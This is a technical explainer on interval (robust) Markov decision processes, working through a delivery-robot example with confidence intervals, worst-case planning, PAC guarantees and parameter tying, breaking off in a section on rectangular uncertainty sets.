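# Uncertain Markov decision processes: planning when transition probabilities are known only as intervals

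## What an uncertain Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It came out of operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it to plan robot movements, medical treatments and the running of communication networks. The model lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state and, for every action, the probability of each possible next state. It treats these probabilities as exact, but in practice they are usually estimates from a limited number of trials, so a plan that is best for the estimates may be poor for the real system.

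An uncertain MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP but replaces each exact transition probability with a set of possible values. The set is usually an interval, such as [0.60, 0.95]. Much of the literature calls this model a "robust MDP".

### States, policies and the Bellman equation

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, r, P, p₀). S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the decision-maker takes action a in state s, so for each pair (s, a) these probabilities sum to one over all next states s′. The reward for that move is r(s, a, s′), and p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

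A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case, it takes the whole history of states and actions so far and returns a probability for each action. A stationary deterministic policy simply assigns one fixed action to each state. This simplicity matters to whoever has to use the policy. In medical treatment, for example, Grand-Clément notes that it would be hard to explain to practitioners why the policy chooses a treatment at random each time a patient returns to the same condition.

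To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one is the expected discounted return, the average total of rewards when each later reward counts for less:

V(s; π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in s and following policy π.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. The function V is the value of the policy.

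Trying every policy is hopeless even in small models, because two actions in each of 50 states already make about 10¹⁵ stationary deterministic policies. The Bellman equation avoids the search. Write V(s) for the best value that any policy can achieve from s. Then

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

In words, the best value of a state is the value of its best action, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The right-hand side also defines an update rule, the Bellman operator, which turns a guess for V into a better one. Applying it repeatedly is called value iteration. Once the values converge, the action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy.

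Many planning problems have no stream of rewards, only a place to get to. Dave Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, gives the corresponding equation in a set of lecture slides. Goal states have value 1, and elsewhere

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

so that V(s) is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the goal. There is a small trap here. In a state that the system can never leave, the equation reads V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies. The correct values are the smallest non-negative ones that solve the equations, and these give a dead end the value 0. For this objective, as for discounted return, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal.

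### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction J and has to reach a goal G, but may end up in a state X where it is permanently stuck. It has two actions at J. "Short" sends it through a narrow corridor. By the best estimates, it then reaches G with probability 0.90, X with probability 0.05 and a detour D with probability 0.05. "Long" takes it to D for certain. D has only one action, which leads to G with probability 0.70, back to J with probability 0.20 and to X with probability 0.10.

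The single MDP built from these point estimates is the nominal model. Value iteration starts with V(G) = 1 and zero everywhere else. After one update, V(J) is 0.90 and V(D) is 0.70. A second update gives V(J) = 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.935 and V(D) = 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.88, and a third gives 0.944 and 0.887, already close to the limit. One can also solve directly for the values of the two stationary policies. If the robot always chooses "short", then V(J) = 0.90 + 0.05 V(D) and V(D) = 0.70 + 0.20 V(J), so V(J) = 0.935 / 0.99, or about 0.944. If it always chooses "long", V(J) equals V(D), and V(D) = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. In the nominal model, "short" is therefore better by about seven percentage points.

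The preference for "short" depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose the chance of coming out on the detour really is 0.05, but the corridor traps the robot more often than estimated. The two policies tie when "short" leads straight to G with probability 0.831, because 0.831 + 0.05 × 0.875 is 0.875. The robot then gets stuck in the corridor about 12 times in 100 instead of 5, and if it gets stuck more often than that, "long" is better. If the corridor's true probabilities were 0.60 for G and 0.35 for X, a robot that always chose "short" would reach its goal with probability 0.641, compared with 0.875 for "long". The nominal calculation doesn't show this risk, because it returns 0.944 whether the estimates rest on ten trips or ten thousand.

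The example is artificial, but the effect is common. In Parker's slides, a robot moves on a grid of six cells, and a small shift in a few probabilities changes its best first move from east to south.

### Randomness and ignorance

The robot's next trip through the corridor is uncertain in two ways. Even someone who knew the true probabilities could not be sure whether this particular trip will succeed. This remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. The planner also doesn't know whether the chance of success is 0.90 or 0.75, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Parker illustrates the difference with two coins. The first is fair, so it lands heads with probability one half, and no amount of study will improve the prediction of the next toss. The second has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked, and a single toss would reveal which.

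An ordinary MDP can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, explain why it is awkward to represent epistemic uncertainty in the same way. Their example is a car whose mass, which affects how it accelerates, is somewhere between 950 and 1050 kg. If we don't know which masses are likelier, we have no logical ground for putting a probability distribution on them and then computing the "probability" that the car behaves in a certain way. If we do know, a Bayesian model can use that knowledge. In the robot's corridor, epistemic uncertainty lies on top of aleatoric uncertainty, because the planner is ignorant about a probability.

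The line between the two depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model, which tracks more variables, can sometimes explain what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. If the robot gets stuck mainly when the corridor floor is wet, a model that includes the state of the floor can attribute part of the randomness to wetness, which a sensor could detect. The same work makes an exception for radioactive decay and quantum measurement, where the randomness is physical law and no richer model removes it.

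It is safer to define epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge than as uncertainty that more data can reduce, which is a common textbook definition. The textbook definition is reasonable for the corridor, where more trips would give more precise estimates of the probabilities, but it fails in general. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data from the same source helps, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses interval models in which part of the uncertainty is about causes.

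### The interval model

An interval MDP, which older papers call a bounded-parameter MDP, has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one. In place of P it has two functions, a lower bound l(s, a, s′) and an upper bound u(s, a, s′), with 0 ≤ l ≤ u ≤ 1. For each state and action the possible distributions over next states are

U(s, a) = { p : Σₛ′ p(s′) = 1, and l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′ }.

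This is the uncertainty set for the pair (s, a). Choosing one distribution from U(s, a) for every state and action produces an ordinary MDP, and the interval MDP represents all such MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for a program that analyses these models, shows how little code must change to create an interval MDP. To convert a model of a dice game, the user only replaces the probability of each face with an interval extending 1/36 to either side of it.

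The robot's intervals are these:

| From | Action | To | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | short | G | 0.90 | [0.60, 0.95] |
| J | short | X | 0.05 | [0.02, 0.35] |
| J | short | D | 0.05 | [0.02, 0.10] |
| J | long | D | 1 | [1, 1] |
| D | proceed | G | 0.70 | [0.65, 0.75] |
| D | proceed | J | 0.20 | [0.15, 0.25] |
| D | proceed | X | 0.10 | [0.08, 0.12] |

The corridor's intervals are wide and the detour's are narrow, as one would expect if the robot had used the detour far more often. Deriving such bounds from counts of past trips is a separate statistical problem.

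Because probabilities must sum to one, some combinations of values within the intervals are not valid distributions. The lowest values for "short", 0.60, 0.02 and 0.02, add up to only 0.64. If the chance of G is 0.60, the other 0.40 must be split between X and D. At most 0.35 of it can go to X, so at least 0.05 goes to D. Geometrically, the distributions over three next states lie in a plane, and the six bounds cut out a region of it. For "short" the region is a hexagon, whose corners (in the order G, X, D) are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), (0.95, 0.02, 0.03), (0.88, 0.02, 0.10), (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.63, 0.35, 0.02). In general, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) observes, every constraint on p is linear, so U(s, a) is a convex polytope, a flat-sided region with finitely many corners. This shape is a large part of why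 interval MDPs are easy to compute with.

A careless modeller can write bounds that no distribution reaches. Lecture slides on the website of PRISM, another program for analysing probabilistic models, give the intervals [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8] for two next states. Because the two probabilities sum to one, the first must be at least 0.2 and the second at least 0.6. The intervals shrink to [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] without excluding any valid distribution. If the lower bounds add up to more than one, or the upper bounds to less than one, the set of valid distributions is empty and the model contains a mistake. The robot's intervals pass both checks, and each of their endpoints occurs in some valid distribution.

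### What an interval leaves open

The interval [0.60, 0.95] gives only bounds on the probability, with no distribution over the values between them. It does not imply that 0.775 is the likeliest value or that all values are equally likely. People sometimes assume a distribution anyway, usually by taking midpoints. In the robot example, the midpoints for "short" are 0.775, 0.185 and 0.06, which sum to 1.02, so they are not in the uncertainty set. The definition also allows the point estimate, 0.90, to be near the top of its interval.

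A modeller may want a distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and have grounds for one. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat these probabilities as random variables and judge a policy by applying a risk measure to its random return. A risk measure condenses a random outcome into one number, with more or less weight on the bad cases. This approach can distinguish remote possibilities from likely ones, whereas an interval model counts every point in the set equally, including any corner of the hexagon that belongs to it. However, the modeller has to specify much less to use intervals.

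An uncertainty set can represent variation in the transition probabilities as well as ignorance of them. Badings and colleagues say the epistemic reading requires that one true MDP exists in the set. When this holds, as it often does, observation can narrow the set towards that MDP. But suppose the corridor is crowded at noon and empty at night, and the modeller leaves the time of day out of the model. The chance of getting through then varies, and the interval covers the range of variation. More trips would give better estimates of the ends of that range but would not bring them together. Similarly, a modeller who merges many detailed states into one coarse state can use an interval to cover the differences among them. The formula for U(s, a) is the same in all these cases, so a reader has to find out where an interval MDP's bounds came from to know what they represent.

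### Planning for the worst model in the set

With a set of models in place of a single one, a policy no longer has a single value. The robot that always chooses "short" has a 0.944 chance of success in the nominal model, 0.641 in the less friendly one above, and other chances elsewhere in the set. Something has to turn this spread into a score. The standard choice is to score each policy by its worst case and pick the policy whose worst case is best:

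max over policies π of ( min over models P in U of V(s₀; π, P) ).

Here U is the uncertainty set for the whole model and s₀ is the starting state. The result is the robust value, and a policy that attains it is a robust policy. When the goal is to minimize the objective, the problem becomes a min-max.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the problem as a game between an agent, who picks actions, and an adversary called nature, who picks probabilities from the uncertainty set to minimize the agent's reward. The adversary is a device for ensuring that the answer holds for every model in the set. A robot following the robust policy is guaranteed to reach G with at least the probability given by the robust value, but only if the true transition probabilities lie inside the intervals.

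The order of max and min matters. The planner commits to a policy before nature chooses the transition probabilities, so each policy is judged by the model that is worst for it. A robot that never enters the corridor is affected only by the uncertainty about the detour, not by the wide intervals on "short". A robot that always enters the corridor is affected by both. This is why the robust solution of the example is "long", even though the nominal model favors "short". If the order were reversed, the planner would learn the true probabilities first and then pick the best policy for them. Such a planner never does worse than one that commits first, and may do better.

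Replacing the inner min by a max gives the optimistic value, which is the best result achievable if the transition probabilities are the most favorable ones the intervals allow. A policy's value in the true model lies between its worst-case and best-case values, so the gap between them measures how much the missing knowledge could matter. Badings and colleagues note that optimism is also useful in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and an optimistic score encourages them to explore.

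Most current work on interval MDPs takes the adversarial view. For example, in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose the probabilities within the intervals, in models that may come from finite data, and then check complex requirements on the system's behaviour over time. As Suilen and colleagues explain, one must also decide whether nature's choices in different states depend on one another and whether its earlier choices restrict its later ones, which the formula does not specify.

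### Where the model came from

The problem is nearly as old as the MDP. Silver studied it in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). Ten years later, Satia and Lave formulated it as a game in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). They adapted policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, to both the pessimistic (max-min) and optimistic (max-max) problems. They also treated a Bayesian version with a distribution over the unknown probabilities, and used the pessimistic and optimistic solutions to bound its value from below and above.

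White and Eldeib, in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), described the unknown distribution for each state and action by a finite list of linear inequalities, and gave new algorithms for finding the max-min policy. Such inequalities can express intervals, but also statements like "success is at least twice as likely as failure". Givan, Leach and Dean, in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), narrowed the description further, to upper and lower bounds on each transition probability and each reward. This special case can be solved efficiently. They also gave each state an interval of values rather than a single value, so that the answer has the same form as the input.

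Two pieces of work from the early 2000s then shaped most later research. In *Robust dynamic programming*, a 2002 technical report that became a journal article in 2005, Iyengar objected that earlier papers which confined the probabilities to a polytope did not discuss how to construct it, and that their methods required at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. Iyengar instead built the sets from statistical confidence regions. The main theoretical contribution was to identify the condition under which a robust version of the Bellman equation, with a minimum over U(s, a) inside the maximum over actions, gives the robust value. This condition, called rectangularity, requires that nature's choice of distribution at one state and action not limit its choices elsewhere. Interval MDPs satisfy it by construction, because each U(s, a) has its own bounds.

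Iyengar acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had reached the computational results first, but complained that their early report never proved that its recursion gave the right value. Their published article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), proves that max-min and min-max are equal for the problem they study, so under their conditions the planner loses nothing by moving first. It also shows that with well-chosen uncertainty sets, based on likelihood or entropy, a robust update takes almost the same amount of computation as an ordinary one. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time than the classical one, even when they had only a crude guess of the level of uncertainty.

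## Turning transition counts into intervals

The bounds in an interval MDP usually come from past data. In a sepsis example from *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, a different dosage at one step would have prevented a bad outcome under a model estimated from past trajectories, but not under other probabilities that fit the same data. Suilen and colleagues point out that errors can also accumulate along a path through a learned model, because each step relies on another estimate.

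Suppose the delivery robot has a log of 20 trips through the corridor and 2,000 along the detour:

| State and action | Trips | Ended in G | Ended in X | Ended in D | Ended in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, short | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | – |
| D, proceed | 2,000 | 1,400 | 200 | – | 400 |

If the robot took a given action in a given state n times, and k of those trips ended in a particular next state, the point estimate of that transition's probability is p̂ = k/n. The estimates from this log match the nominal model exactly, although the second row has a hundred times as much data as the first.

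### An interval for one transition

For a single next state, such as G after "short", each trip either ends there or does not, so the 20 trips are like 20 tosses of a coin with unknown bias p. A confidence interval is a range, computed from n, k and a permitted error probability δ, that contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random data, so if someone repeated the 20 trips many times and computed an interval each time, at most a fraction δ of the intervals would miss p in the long run.

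The simplest method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. For coin tosses it reads

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ c ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for c gives the half-width of the interval:

c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 0.30 for n = 20 and 0.03 for n = 2,000. A hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower. For the corridor, the interval around 0.90 is [0.60, 1.00], capped at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

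Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for counts of successes, whose distribution is known exactly once p is fixed. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson used that distribution directly. The lower end of their interval is the value of p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer would have probability δ/2. If k = 0 the lower end is 0, and if k = n the upper end is 1. For 18 successes in 20 and δ = 0.05, the interval is [0.683, 0.988]. Its width is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for Hoeffding's interval even after that is cut off at 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, because Hoeffding's formula is only an upper bound on the tail probabilities that Clopper and Pearson compute exactly.

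*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys such methods for use with MDPs. It recommends either Clopper-Pearson or the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. The Wilson interval is somewhat narrower when p̂ is near one half, while Clopper-Pearson does better near 0 and 1. The paper rejects several standard textbook intervals because they either fail for small samples or reach the promised confidence only on average over the possible values of p. One of these is the Wald interval, which is p̂ plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After 20 successes in 20 trips, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 1, which would make failure impossible, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives [0.83, 1].

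### Dividing the error budget

The robot's model has six unknown probabilities, three for the corridor and three for the detour. "Long" has only one possible result, so it needs no estimate. If each of the six intervals has a 5 percent chance of not containing the true probability, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30 percent. One wrong interval excludes the true model from the uncertainty set.

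The usual remedy is the union bound. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are dependent. To keep that sum at δ, the modeller gives each of m intervals an error probability of δ/m, which for the robot is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. Hoeffding's half-width grows from 0.30 to 0.37 for the corridor and from 0.030 to 0.037 for the detour. The Clopper-Pearson interval for G after "short" becomes [0.606, 0.995], and the one for X becomes [0.0002, 0.324].

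These last figures account for much of the robot's table of intervals, including the lower bound of 0.60 for G and the upper bound of 0.35 for X. The table's detour intervals contain the Clopper-Pearson intervals and are slightly wider. For X after "proceed", the interval from the log is roughly [0.083, 0.119] and the table has [0.08, 0.12]. But 20 trips cannot justify the table's other bounds for the corridor, such as the limit of 0.10 on D. The modeller needs another source for those, perhaps long records from similar corridors.

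Dividing δ among the transitions widens the intervals only moderately, because δ enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. With a million unknown transitions and n = 2,000 for each, the half-width is 0.066, a little over twice what it would be for a single transition. An action with two possible results needs only one interval, and so only one share of δ, because when p₁ is within c of its estimate, p₂ = 1 − p₁ is too. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that this doesn't work for three results, since errors of up to c in two of the probabilities allow an error of up to 2c in the third.

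Knowing what the model is for can reduce the number of samples further. Someone who wants only the probability of reaching a goal can ignore the transition probabilities in states from which success is already certain or impossible. They can also ignore those inside a group of states where the robot can stay indefinitely and get from any state to any other with probability 1. All states in such a group have the same value, so only the exits matter. Together with the better intervals, these shortcuts reduced the number of samples needed in experiments by up to a factor of about a hundred.

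### From separate intervals to a set of distributions

The uncertainty set for an action is the intersection of the box formed by its intervals and the probability simplex, the set of all valid distributions over the next states. If each interval contains its point estimate, the intersection can't be empty, since the point estimates sum to one. It can be empty if the bounds were collected from several sources.

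The modeller can then tighten any endpoint that no valid distribution reaches. The highest value that p(s′) can take is limited by what the other next states require at minimum, and its lowest value by what they can absorb at most:

u′(s′) = min( u(s′), 1 − sum of the other lower bounds ),

l′(s′) = max( l(s′), 1 − sum of the other upper bounds ).

Suppose an engineer says that the corridor traps the robot at least 2 percent of the time and sends it to the detour between 2 and 10 percent of the time. Together with the interval [0.60, 1.00] for G and the upper bound of 0.35 for X, these bounds lower the maximum probability of G from 1.00 to 0.96. One pass with the original bounds is enough, and if the set is not empty, some valid distribution attains each new endpoint.

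Tightening the intervals removes no valid distribution, so it doesn't change the robust value. It matters when a person or a calculation takes the intervals one at a time. The formulas in the work on counterfactuals mentioned above could not simply use the most extreme endpoint of every interval, because a single valid model has to attain all these endpoints together.

If the log contains no trip from the corridor to D, the interval for D starts at 0, and nature may set the transition's probability to 0. This complicates planning for some objectives because it changes which states are reachable. A modeller who knows the transition exists can replace the lower bound of 0 with a tiny positive number. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) used 10⁻⁸.

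### Boxes, balls and other shapes

One can also bound the error of the whole distribution at once. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities over all next states. An L1 ball of radius ε contains every distribution within L1 distance ε of the estimate. Moving probability m from some next states to others produces an L1 distance of 2m, so nature can move at most ε/2 in total.

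Weissman and colleagues supplied the radius in 2003. For an action with b possible next states, their inequality, as *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) states it, is

P( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2ᵇ − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

which gives the radius

ε = √( 2 ln((2ᵇ − 2)/δ) / n ).

The factor 2ᵇ − 2 counts the groups of next states whose estimated probability can be wrong. There are 2ᵇ groups in total, and the estimate is always right for two of them, the empty group and the group of all next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each remaining group and adding up the error probabilities yields the bound. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives an elementary proof along these lines. A box uses fewer conditions, 2b, because it limits only the error for each single next state,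 upwards and downwards.

With three next states the two counts are equal, since 2 × 3 and 2³ − 2 are both 6. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the error for any two states together is the same size as the error for the third, so limiting the three single errors limits every group as well. If both constructions have the same total budget and the box uses Hoeffding's half-width, they produce the same set. In the robot's corridor, with half of the 5 percent budget for each of the two uncertain actions, either construction lets nature move a probability of 0.37 from G to X.

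The difference between the box and the L1 ball grows with the number of next states. With ten next states, n = 1,000 and a budget of 0.05 for this one action, the box gives each interval an error probability of 0.005 and hence a half-width of √(ln(400)/2000), or 0.055. Nature can raise five of the probabilities by 0.055 each and lower the other five by the same amount, which moves 0.27 of probability in total. The L1 ball has radius √(2 ln(20,440)/1000), or 0.141, so it lets nature move only 0.07. The box allows all ten estimates to be off by their maximum in the most harmful pattern, even though sampling would hardly ever produce such an outcome. The ball excludes it because Weissman's inequality also limits the combined error of each group of five. The extra conditions add little to the radius because their number, 1,022 instead of 20, appears inside a logarithm.

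The larger set is still better for some problems. Suppose all ten estimated probabilities are 0.10, and five next states have value 1 while the other five have value 0. The action's estimated value is 0.50, and its worst-case value is 0.23 with the box and 0.43 with the ball. If instead only one next state has value 0 and the rest have value 1, the action's value falls only when that state's probability rises. The box allows a rise of at most 0.055 and the ball 0.070, so the box is slightly better, with a worst-case value of 0.845 compared with 0.830 for the ball.

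The box and the L1 ball are both polytopes, and a modeller can also use a general polytope, as White and Eldeib did. One such polytope is the intersection of a box and a ball, each built with half the budget. In the example with ten next states, no single probability can then shift by more than 0.058 and the total movement is at most 0.073, so for both patterns of values the result is close to that of the better shape. The inner problem is harder, however, because a general polytope needs a linear program, while boxes and L1 balls have fast special methods.

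Meggendorfer and colleagues nevertheless prefer separate intervals. They would first add intermediate states to the model so that every random choice has just two results. In the corridor, a first draw would decide whether the robot reaches G, and if it doesn't, a second would decide between X and D. With two results, Weissman's bound is the same as Hoeffding's, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) likewise observes that it is then no tighter than Clopper-Pearson. The argument is sound for a single two-way choice, but in a chain of them, the later choices can have little data. Only two corridor trips failed to reach G, one ending in X and one in D, so at δ = 0.05 the interval for X in the second draw is [0.01, 0.99].

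### What the guarantee covers

If the intervals meet their conditions, the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its value in the real system. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. It covers all policies at once, so it still holds for a policy that the planner chooses using the same data.

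For a robot that always takes "long", the worst distribution at D within the table's intervals gives G probability 0.65, J 0.23 and X 0.12. The chance of reaching the goal is then 0.65/0.77, or 0.844. So, with 95 percent confidence, "long" succeeds on a future trip with probability at least 0.844. The 95 percent refers to the procedure that turned the log into intervals, which may fail for at most one log in 20. A planner with an unlucky log gets a wrong bound and no warning. Even a correct bound may be far below the true probability.

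The interval's guarantee mainly requires that the recorded results of an action be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Twenty corridor trips on the same afternoon may all meet the same parked trolley, in which case they provide much less information than 20 independent trips. If the robot's wheels wear down, old records no longer describe how it moves, and adding more of them only narrows the interval around an outdated value. If the robot uploads its record only on arrival, the log also omits trips that ended in X, and no choice of δ corrects for that.

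When data come from whole trajectories, how often the robot visits D depends on what happened on earlier moves, so n is random, whereas the formulas assume it was fixed in advance. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) contains an argument for this case, in which someone has drawn an endless stack of results for every state and action beforehand, and each visit reveals the next one. The timing of the visits may depend on anything, but the first n results in the stack are still independent draws for every fixed n. It is therefore enough to divide the error budget over all possible values of n as well. If the robot's log could contain up to 2,020 visits to any one pair, this widens the Hoeffding intervals by a factor of about 1.5. A planner who keeps collecting data until an interval looks narrow enough also violates the fixed-n assumption, as Kueffner,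 Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in detail in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*.

Leaving a possible next state out of the model is more dangerous than having no record of it in the log. Suppose there is a staircase S beyond the corridor, and none of the 20 trips ended there. If the model lists S as possible, Clopper-Pearson gives it the interval [0, 0.17] at δ = 0.05, and a robust plan will take the stairs into account. If the model doesn't list S, its probability is implicitly zero. Yet an event with probability 0.01 fails to appear in 20 trips about 82 percent of the time. Kueffner and colleagues point out that, for questions about the unlimited future, no finite sample can rule out a missing transition by itself. The modeller also has to know which transitions are possible, or at least a positive lower bound on their probabilities.

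If nobody has tried an action, the guarantee still holds but is uninformative. With n = 0, every listed next state gets the interval [0, 1], and the corresponding L1 ball has radius 2 and contains every distribution. If the robot had never entered the corridor, nature could send it to X with certainty, so the worst-case value of "short" would be zero. A robust planner with a fixed dataset therefore avoids untested actions whenever a tested one has a better worst-case value, however good the untested ones may be.

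Rarely tried actions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Brorholt and colleagues used learned interval MDPs to build shields, which are filters that block actions that can't be shown to be safe under the model. They tested several ways of estimating the model in five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions each. With PAC intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality and a total δ of 0.1, the estimates sometimes never became precise enough for any action to pass the pessimistic shield, which then fell back on permitting the actions that looked least unsafe. By default they used a different kind of interval, which narrows faster but has no PAC guarantee.

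### Using known links between transitions

All the constructions so far estimate each transition, or each action's distribution, from its own data, but the modeller often also knows how some of the probabilities are related. Suppose the robot gets stuck only when a wheel slips, the floor is the same everywhere, and the corridor is half as long as the detour. Then it may be reasonable to write the probability of getting stuck as θ on the detour and θ/2 in the corridor, with one unknown θ. The 2,000 detour trips put θ between 0.08 and 0.12, so the probability of getting stuck in the corridor is between 0.04 and 0.06. The 20 corridor trips alone could only exclude values above 0.32.

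This would reverse the robot's decision. If the probability is at most 0.06 for X and 0.10 for D, the corridor leads straight to G with probability at least 0.84. Always choosing "short" then succeeds with probability at least 0.926, compared with 0.844 for "long".

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. It starts from a parametric MDP, in which each transition probability is a known expression in a few unknown parameters. Where several transitions have the same expression, the method pools their counts, an established technique called parameter tying. It then computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each distinct expression and divides the error budget among these expressions rather than among all transitions. The paper's largest aircraft model has about 4.3 million transitions but 2,881 distinct expressions.

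The new step is to turn the intervals into constraints on the parameters. If the data give the interval [l, u] for a transition probability f(θ), the constraint is l ≤ f(θ) ≤ u. The region of parameter values that satisfy every constraint contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose two transitions from different states have probabilities θ and 1 − θ, and the data give [0.4, 0.7] for both. The first interval requires θ to be at least 0.4, and the second requires it to be at most 0.6, so both intervals shrink to [0.4, 0.6] without any new data.

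Planning directly with the region is hard in general, because a shared parameter links the transition probabilities at different states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose the resulting set of models in simpler sets, which keeps the guarantee but loses some precision. The version that works best overall solves two linear programs for each expression to find its smallest and largest values over the region, then uses these as the bounds of an ordinary interval MDP. A version that needs less computation first replaces the region with a separate range for each parameter, but this can lose so much information that the new intervals are wider than the original ones. When expressions contain products of parameters, the method replaces each product with linear inequalities that enclose it.

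They tested the method on six families of models and sampled 100,000 trajectories from each model under a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, with δ = 0.001. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, they then computed the lower and upper bounds that the data could certify. In the table, the baseline already includes pooling, and the last column uses the two linear programs per expression:

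| Model | Quantity | Pooled intervals | Intervals after using the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 50 × 50 grid | Probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft avoidance, 200 × 40 grid | Probability of success | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game, 150 rounds | Expected final money | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Customer engagement, 1,000 levels | Expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
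| Underwater glider, 106 × 99 grid | Expected travel time | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |

For the rover, the pooled intervals give a lower bound of zero, which guarantees nothing, while using the links gives a useful guarantee from the same trajectories. The extra computation was modest, 115 seconds instead of 92. A tighter enclosure, which keeps the dependencies within each action's distribution, improved the aircraft bounds further, to 0.769 and 0.838, but it took 4,464 seconds instead of 883 and exceeded the two-hour limit on all three rover models. The recommended version timed out too, on the largest model with two simultaneous betting games, which has 185,209 distinct expressions.

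The sampled trajectories came from models that obey the assumed expressions, so these gains show the benefit of assuming the right expressions. In practice the expressions may be wrong, and the method can partly check for this. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, the region is empty. When the expressions are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against them, and the planner can go back to the original intervals.

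The check is weakest where data are scarce, which is also where a link has the most influence. If the corridor has a hazard of its own and traps the robot 20 percent of the time, there is still about a 7 percent chance that the robot gets stuck at most once in 20 trips. The corridor interval from such a log is wide enough to be compatible with the assumed θ/2, so the region is not empty, and the planner would certify "short" at 0.926 when its true chance of success is at most about 0.80.

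## Deciding how unknown probabilities may vary together and over time

The worst case depends on the intervals and on the rules for how nature chooses probabilities within them. These rules specify whether nature's choice at one state restricts its choice at another, whether it may choose again when the robot returns to the same state, and whether it sees the robot's action before choosing. For the same intervals, different rules can produce different robust values and sometimes different policies.

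### Separate and linked choices

Suilen and colleagues explain the possible links with a small model. In state s₀ the planner can choose action a or action b, and in state s₂ there is only one action. Three probabilities are unknown: x is the probability that a leads from s₀ to s₁, y is the probability that b does, and z is the probability of returning from s₂ to s₀. Here are three uncertainty sets over these variables:

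| Set | x | y | z | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | in [0.1, 0.9] | in [0.1, 0.9] | in [0.1, 0.9] | (s,a)-rectangular |
| U₂ | in [0.1, 0.4] | 2x | in [0.1, 0.9] | s-rectangular |
| U₃ | in [0.1, 0.4] | 2x | x | non-rectangular |

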